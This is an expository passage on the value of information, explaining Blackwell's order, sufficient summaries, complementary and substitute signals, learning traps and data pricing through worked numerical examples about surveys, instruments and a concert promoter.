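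If the condition holds in every period, a person with the better source always knows either the state or what the other source has shown so far, and can copy any strategy based on the other source. If the condition fails in some period, we can choose a problem in which only that period's action matters, and the theorem for single decisions applies. For example, a weekly magazine that reprints every article from a daily newspaper gives its readers the same information as the newspaper on the day the magazine comes out, but fails the condition on the other six days.

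Blackwell's order gives less guidance about which signal to learn first. Whitmeyer and Williams adapt an example in which a person should take the weaker of two tests first. State 1 has a prior probability of 0.8. A bold action has a payoff of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and a cautious action has a payoff of 0.9 in state 1 and 1 in state 0. One test is right 75 per cent of the time, the other 67 per cent, and their errors are independent. After the first test, the person can act at once or give up a little payoff to wait for the other result.

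The bold action is better only if the probability of state 1 is above 10/11, which requires two positive results. The person should therefore wait for the second result only if the first is positive, and otherwise choose caution immediately. The final choice is the same whichever test comes first. But the stronger test is positive 65 per cent of the time and the weaker one 60 per cent, so the person waits less often by starting with the weaker test.

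Reveal-or-refine never produces such a reversal. It does not rank these tests, because the result of the stronger one does not determine the result of the weaker one. The independence that protects a summary from later signals prevents a ranking here.

Bahadur (1954), in *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions*, extended the case for sufficient summaries to experiments that run in stages. Greenshtein (1993), in *A Note on Bahadur's Transitivity*, explains that in some sequential problems people can base their decisions on a series of summaries, one for each stage, and lose nothing. Each summary must be sufficient, and the series must be transitive, meaning that in every state the current summary predicts the next one as well as the full record does.

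The instrument example meets both requirements if the summary is the count at the first stage and the working instrument's reading after the engineer's report. When the readings disagree, the working instrument has an 80 per cent chance of having shown the true state, whichever instrument read "yes". The count is therefore enough to decide whether to guess now or wait for the engineer. But someone who waits still needs both readings to work out the next summary. The theorem justifies deciding from the summary at each stage, but not discarding the individual readings.

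### Is the full record worth keeping?

Suppose there is a probability q that someone will identify the broken instrument before the guess. Keeping both readings instead of the count is then worth 0.15q per guess, or 0.015 if q is 10 per cent. On average the count takes 1.5 bits to store and the two readings take 2, so here the full record is almost certainly worth the extra half bit.

Large projects may be unable to keep or easily share their raw data. Blocker and Meng describe how NASA processes its satellites' raw readings, called Level 0 data, into increasingly condensed versions. Scientists rarely use Level 0 directly, and the process typically becomes irreversible at Level 2. In 2013, the planners of a large solar telescope expected to be unable to keep the Level 0 or even the Level 1 data. Biologists who measure thousands of genes at once struggle to share their raw data because the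 files are so big.

Detailed data also takes more attention to use. Most researchers choose condensed data because turning raw readings into a finished model is too intricate for them, and the condensed version saves them a lot of thought and computing. More detail can even make their results worse. To benefit from standard errors, for example, an analyst must know that the numbers are standard errors and give the more precise estimates more weight. People easily misuse signals that contain all the information they need, as the students did when they averaged overlapping forecasts.

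Condensed data can also mislead when the question changes. Astronomers used the same observations to estimate the temperature of dust clouds and the spectral index, a property of the dust's radiation. Several studies then correlated the two sets of estimates and found a negative relationship, contrary to earlier theory. According to Blocker and Meng, researchers who later modelled the measurement errors concluded that the negative correlations came from improper processing. The estimates may serve well enough for the temperature of one cloud, but they were a poor basis for studying the relationship because the errors in the two quantities were related.

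For privacy, the danger is that a record can be combined with later information. The detail that makes a hospital's files useful to a future researcher also helps someone with other information identify a patient. Summaries can reveal private information too. If a firm publishes a department's total salary bill before and after one person leaves, and nobody else's pay changes, the difference between the totals is that person's salary, even though each total reveals little by itself.

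A summary that is sufficient for the state θ and the likely nuisance parameters λ together is often a good compromise between the shortest summary and the full record. The result about conditionally independent signals then applies with (θ, λ) in place of θ. The summary stays lossless when news about λ arrives, because that news is unrelated to the signals once λ is known. If each instrument had taken 1,000 readings, with independent errors and constant accuracy, this would mean storing one count per instrument instead of a single total or all 2,000 readings. The engineer's report would then be worth as much to someone with the two counts as to someone with every reading.

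Blocker and Meng prove a similar result for several research teams whose measurement errors are unrelated. If each team keeps a summary that is sufficient for the quantities it tried to measure and for its own nuisance parameters, the summaries together lose no information, whatever scientific model later researchers adopt. Each summary is longer than the team would need if it knew the later model.

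Their framework also shows which later data are safe to add. Results from new biological samples are safe, even if they come from the same equipment, because they are independent of the old measurements given the unknown parameters. A second analysis of the same sample is not safe, because both analyses share whatever was peculiar to that sample. A laboratory that expects to repeat its measurements on stored samples therefore has more reason to keep its original readings than one that will only test new samples.

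## Is a bundle of signals worth more or less than its parts?

A signal's value depends on what its receiver already has. The engineer's report about the broken instrument is worth nothing to someone without the readings, but it is valuable to someone who has them. We therefore cannot value a bundle by adding up what each signal would be worth on its own.

The shop's two surveys are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Separately they are worth 0.282 and 0.178, which adds up to 0.460, but together they are worth only 0.297. A shop that already has the first survey gains 0.015 from the second.

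A coded message and its key are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the sender tosses a coin to choose the key. If the key is 0, the message is the state, and if the key is 1, the message is the opposite. The message and the key are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either state, so neither alone changes anyone's beliefs about the state, but together they reveal it. Someone who wins 1 for guessing the state correctly gains nothing from either alone and 0.5 on average from both. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses such a pair to show that signals can have value only in combination.

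One bit, whether the message and the key match, is a sufficient summary of the pair. A match means that the state is 0. But somebody has to see both signals to compute that bit. If the owners of the message and the key each reduced their own signal to what it shows about the state, as the two hospitals did with their cures, both would send nothing.

### Complements and substitutes

Let V1 and V2 be the values of two signals on their own in a given decision problem, and V12 their value together. The signals are complements in that problem if V12 is at least V1 + V2, so that each is worth at least as much once the other is known as it is alone. They are substitutes if V12 is at most V1 + V2. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, use each term only for pairs that meet its condition in every decision problem.

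A message and its key are complements in every decision, meaning that the pair is worth at least as much as the two signals valued separately. The same is true of any pair in which one signal is no evidence by itself, such as a weather forecast and the forecaster's qualifications. That signal is worth nothing alone (V2 = 0), and the pair cannot be worth less than the other signal (V12 ≥ V1). Two advisers who repeat the same source are substitutes in every decision, because the second one's advice adds nothing to the first's.

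Nobody can check every decision problem one at a time, but Börgers and colleagues reduce the question to a single Blackwell comparison. Halving both sides of the condition for complements gives

½ · V12 + ½ · 0 ≥ ½ · V1 + ½ · V2.

Each side is the value of receiving signals chosen by a coin toss. On the left, the decision maker receives both signals after heads and nothing after tails. On the right, they receive the first signal after heads and the second after tails. The signals are complements in every decision exactly when "both or nothing" ranks at least as high as "one or the other" in the Blackwell order, and substitutes in every decision exactly when "one or the other" ranks at least as high.

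With the message and the key, "one or the other" never changes anyone's beliefs, while "both or nothing" reveals the state half the time. A bundle can also be worth exactly the sum of its parts. Suppose that on each occasion just one of two sources reveals the state and the other gives a meaningless reading. Then each coin-toss signal reveals the state half the time and is otherwise uninformative, so the two are equally valuable and V12 = V1 + V2 whatever the decision.

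### Readings that reverse each other's meaning

Two signals can each be informative alone and still be complements. Börgers and colleagues prove that, with two states and two possible readings of each signal, this requires a "meaning reversal". One reading of each signal must raise the probability of the same state when seen alone, but the two readings together must leave that probability no higher than it was at the start. Given such a reversal, the signals are complements if, for each state, the two readings that favour it can occur together.

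They take an example from the economists James Dow and Gary Gorton. One analyst learns whether a technology company's chief engineer is leaving to set up a rival, and another learns whether the engineer's technology is likely to succeed. A good technology is good news for the company if the engineer stays, and a bad one is good news if the engineer leaves, because the rival will fail. The other two combinations are bad news. The table gives numbers for this example, starting from even odds that the company is valuable.

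| Engineer | Technology | Chance if valuable | Chance if not | Probability that it is valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Promising | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Leaves | Doubtful | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Stays | Doubtful | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Leaves | Promising | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Learning only that the engineer is staying raises the probability to 0.6. Learning only that the technology is doubtful also raises it to 0.6, because that rules out the worst case. Learning both lowers it to 0.4. Either signal alone allows a right guess 60 per cent of the time and the pair 80 per cent, so the signals are worth 0.1 each and 0.3 together. The summary "Is it one of the two good combinations?" is also worth 0.3 for this guess, but it is not sufficient because it merges the last two rows.

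We can see why a reversal is necessary by looking at a bet on one of the states, with an expected payoff of zero before any readings. Call a reading + if, taken alone, it favours the bet, and − if it counts against it. For each pair of readings, let G be the probability of that pair times the expected payoff of accepting the bet after seeing it. The four values of G add up to zero. Without a reversal, G(++) is positive and G(−−) is negative.

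If the first signal prevails whenever the two disagree, the second never changes the choice of someone who has the first, so V12 = V1 although V2 is positive. If instead both kinds of disagreement count against the bet, someone with both signals accepts only after ++, and V12 = G(++). Someone with one signal accepts whenever it shows +, so

V1 + V2 = [G(++) + G(+−)] + [G(++) + G(−+)].

This exceeds V12 by G(++) + G(+−) + G(−+), which equals −G(−−) and is positive. The case where both kinds of disagreement favour the bet is symmetric.

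Substitutes are much rarer. In the same setting, Börgers and colleagues show that two signals are substitutes only if, once a person has received the strongest possible evidence for a state from one, the other adds nothing. Almost any small change in the probabilities breaks this condition. Some pairs of signals remain complements after small changes, but the forecast and the qualifications do not. If the qualifications carried slight evidence about the weather, someone almost indifferent between two plans could gain from them alone. A strong forecast, however, would settle the choice regardless of who made it.

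### Why most pairs are neither

Few pairs of signals satisfy a condition that must hold in every decision, just as few pairs can be ranked by the Blackwell order. Consider again the two conditionally independent signals that are each right 80 per cent of the time. If the two states are equally likely and the task is to guess which one holds, the pair is worth no more than either signal alone. Now suppose the decision is whether to act, and acting gains 1 in state 1 and loses 9 in state 0. Acting is worthwhile only if the probability of state 1 is above 0.9. One signal cannot raise it that high but two positive readings can, so each signal alone is worth nothing and the pair is worth 0.14.

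The shop's surveys change sides too, depending on how much a rival product would earn for certain from the same shelf.

| Rival's certain profit | First survey | Second survey | Sum | Both surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.282 | 0.178 | 0.460 | 0.297 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.129 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

In the last row, the second survey is worth three times as much to a shop that already has the first as to a shop that has neither. This is because the rival is so attractive that the shop needs a lot of good news to justify the new product.

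Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, therefore define substitutes and complements for one decision at a time. Their example is a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is probably worth less after the other. The temperature and the dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, so the useful summary is the gap between them. Apart from trivial cases, Chen and Waggoner largely rule out signals that are substitutes in every decision. They also find that it is not always possible to design a decision that makes given signals substitutes.

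Definitions of substitutes come in three strengths, depending on whether the extra information is a whole signal, a summary of it or a garbling of it. Suppose two reports contain the same main finding, worth 0.3, and each also contains half of a code that adds 0.1 when complete. As whole signals, the reports are substitutes, because each is worth 0.3 alone and the two are worth 0.4 together. But the half-code in the second report is worth nothing on its own and 0.1 to someone who has the first report. A summary that kept only the main finding of each report would lose the code.

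Whether a bundle of signals is worth more or less than its parts can also change with beliefs while the payoffs stay fixed. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, study two conditionally independent sources in a setting with three states and three actions, each action suited to a different state.

| Starting probabilities of the three states | Value of source 1 | Value of source 2 | Value of source 2 after source 1 |
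|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09, 0.18, 0.73 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.085 |
| 0.25, 0.17, 0.58 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.094 |

In the first row, no result from source 1 would change the best action, yet source 1 makes source 2 more useful by helping to rule out the first state. Shah and colleagues prove that one source can make another less valuable only if the first could change the decision by itself. This is because, if source 1 never changes the decision, V1 is zero and V12 is at least V2 by Good's theorem. The converse does not hold. In the second row, source 1 can change the decision, but the sources are still complements because they help with different choices.

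### Measuring the disturbance

A bias of unknown size is easier to handle if a second signal measures it. Suppose the shop surveys a town whose residents may be unusually generous or grudging that month. The result is θ + Z + e1, where Z is the town's mood and has variance 4. Economists call this signal confounded, because an unknown other than θ affects it. A second survey asks the same people about a product whose profit the shop already knows, which yields Z + e2. The errors e1 and e2 are independent, each with variance 1.

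On its own, the second result, x2, gives no information about θ. But Z accounts for four fifths of the variance of x2, so the best estimate of Z is 0.8x2, and x1 − 0.8x2 is a sufficient summary.

| What the shop learns | Value |
|---|---|
| First result, x1 | 0.163 |
| Second result, x2 | 0 |
| Sum or plain average | 0.092 |
| Difference, x1 − x2 | 0.230 |
| Both results, or x1 − 0.8x2 | 0.238 |

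Adding the results counts the town's mood twice and makes the first survey less useful. Subtracting them removes the mood but adds a second random error. If Z had unlimited variance, the first result and the sum would both be worthless, while the difference would still be worth 0.230.

### Why nobody may measure it

A measurement that is worth nothing on its own may find no buyer. Liang and Mu (2017), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, imagine researchers who study the same unknown θ one after another. Each may take one reading from one source, and publishes the result. Each wants only the most accurate estimate of θ at that moment. Their main example has three sources, with independent errors of variance 1:

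- Source A measures 3θ + Z.
- Source B measures Z.
- Source C measures θ.

They suggest reading θ as the effect of carbon emissions on temperature. A would be a new climate model with an unknown bias, B would be research into how ecosystems respond to warming, which would reveal that bias, and C would be the existing models.

Dividing a reading from A by 3 gives an estimate of θ whose error has variance (v + 1)/9, where v is the variance of Z. This estimate is better than a reading from C only if v is less than 8. If v is larger, and Z is unrelated to θ, the first researcher chooses C. That reading gives no information about Z, so every later researcher faces the same choice and also chooses C.

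Yet A minus B measures 3θ with an error variance of 2, so one reading from each gives a precision of 4.5, compared with 2 for two readings from C. After 100 researchers have each taken one reading from C, the total precision is 100. If 50 had read A and 50 had read B, the precision would have been at least 225, and the standard error at most 0.067 instead of 0.1.

Liang and Mu show when this can happen in general. It depends on the number of unknowns, including θ, and on the groups of sources that can be combined into an unbiased reading of θ, but not if any member is missing. If every such group has as many sources as there are unknowns, researchers learn about all the disturbances and end up using the best group. If some group is smaller, under a mild condition there are starting beliefs from which researchers never use a source outside it. In the example there are two unknowns, and C alone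 is such a group. Without C, researchers would have to use A and B, so the extra source can leave the community worse off.

The loss has no upper limit. If A measures θ + Z and C measures only θ/L, the best group provides L²/4 times as much precision per reading as C. Researchers who keep using C still eventually learn θ if it never changes, but if it drifts over time, their estimates remain permanently worse.

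More precise readings do not remove the trap, because they improve C as well. Letting each researcher take several readings can remove it, because a researcher with two readings would choose A and B. A funder could also pay for one good study of Z and publish it. Once the variance of Z is below 8, every researcher chooses from A and B. These results are theorems about a model. The climate story illustrates them but does not show that climate research has been stuck in this way.

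### When a little information is worth nothing

A useful kind of signal may be worthless in small amounts. After one green ball from the urn, a second draw was worth nothing for guessing the state, because neither colour could make the other guess better. At that point, any signal that is right between 50 and 60 per cent of the time is also worth nothing, whereas one that is right 70 per cent of the time is worth 0.1.

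The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have no marginal value, even when it always changes the action. Suppose the state θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and someone names a number a and loses (a − θ)². If a signal is right with probability 0.5 + ε, the best number is 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, depending on the signal, and the signal is worth ε². Raising the probability that the signal is right from 0.5 to 0.6 is therefore worth 0.01, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 is worth 0.09.

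Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain the reasoning. With hardly any information, every reading leads to almost the same action as no information would, so it hardly matters how often each reading occurs. Small departures from that action also matter little, because it was already the best. The result requires that the probabilities of the readings change smoothly as information increases from zero, and that the best action move continuously from a single starting point.

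Someone who is indifferent at the start does not meet the second condition. At even odds, a signal that is right with probability p is worth p − 0.5 for guessing the state, so any signal with p above 0.5 has value. A small amount of information can also be a small chance of proof. Proof changes beliefs completely, however rare it is, so the beliefs that follow it do not approach the prior as the amount of information shrinks.

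The result also depends on how we measure the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far it is expected to move beliefs, and assumes that the decision maker receives it in the form most useful for the decision. Even a small amount of information then has value, and each further amount adds no more than the one before. If the decision maker receives it in the least useful form, small amounts are worth nothing at almost every prior.

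Customer surveys rarely come in the ideal form. Suppose again that each customer's answer is θ plus an independent normal error of variance 100.

| Number of answers | Value if the alternative earns 0 | Value if a rival earns 0.5 for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.282 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.380 | 0.182 |

In the middle column, a hundred times the value of one answer is 3.97, about ten times what the shop would pay to know θ exactly. In the last column, a hundred times the value of one answer is practically zero, although a hundred answers together are worth 0.100. If answers cost 0.0008 each, the shop with the rival product would lose money by buying ten and make money by buying a hundred. Chade and Schlee note that such buyers avoid small quantities and that their demand jumps as the price changes.

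### What to pay

A buyer should value a summary by how much it improves their decision, given what they already know. *Selling supplemental information* shows how far that value can be from the sum of the parts' values. A concert promoter can charge each customer $50 or $100. Students, who are 30 per cent of the market, will pay up to $50, and professionals will pay up to $100. One dataset shows who lives in a house and who lives in a flat. Another shows who is married. The only married customers are students in houses and professionals in flats.

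| Data | Average revenue per customer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $70.00 | – |
| Housing | $73.40 | $3.40 |
| Marriage | $70.00 | $0 |
| Both | $85.00 | $15.00 |

With the housing data, the promoter charges $100 to people in houses and $50 to people in flats. If the promoter also learns that someone is married, it is best to switch to the other price, so the marriage data is worth $11.60 to a promoter who has the housing data and nothing to one who has no data. The one-bit summary "student or professional" is worth $15 to a promoter with no data, while the separate values of the housing and marriage data add up to only $3.40. The paper proves that whenever a buyer chooses between two actions, a supplement with only two messages, "switch" and "keep", can provide all the added value.

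If the datasets have different owners, the owners need a way to divide the $15. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities* credits each signal with its Shapley value, the average of what it adds over all the orders in which someone could receive the signals. Here the housing data gets $9.20 and the marriage data $5.80. These shares only divide credit, so a promoter who already has the housing data should still pay up to $11.60 for the marriage data.

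Buyers with a fixed budget also go wrong if they rank signals by their separate values. Chen and Waggoner show that if the signals are substitutes, fast methods can find a bundle worth at least 63 per cent of the best one the buyer can afford. Without that condition, no fast method can guarantee any positive share. For example, if a secret is split among fifty of a hundred signals so that every smaller bundle is worthless, testing smaller bundles doesn't show which fifty to buy.

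Signals that are strong substitutes also lose value if their owner waits. Chen and Waggoner prove that traders with such signals rush to trade in a prediction market, where traders bet on an event and the price summarises what they have revealed. Traders with strong complements wait as long as they can, so the price is a poor summary of what they know until late in the market.

Some buyers pay for access to several sources but will consult only one, as when a doctor picks a test after hearing the patient's complaint. In any one decision, this access is worth as much as the best single source, which is 0.282 for the shop's surveys and zero for the message and the key. Over many decisions, being able to choose is valuable. Suppose there are three states, and one source shows whether the state is the first while another shows whether it is the third. A third source runs one of these two at random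 and says which. Neither of the first two is as good as the random source in every decision, but a buyer who can choose between them after learning the decision always does at least as well. More generally, Wang (2026) proves in *Complementary Information Sources* that a set of sources is at least as good as another source in every decision exactly when some random choice from the set, with the chosen source disclosed, ranks at least as high as that other source in the Blackwell order.
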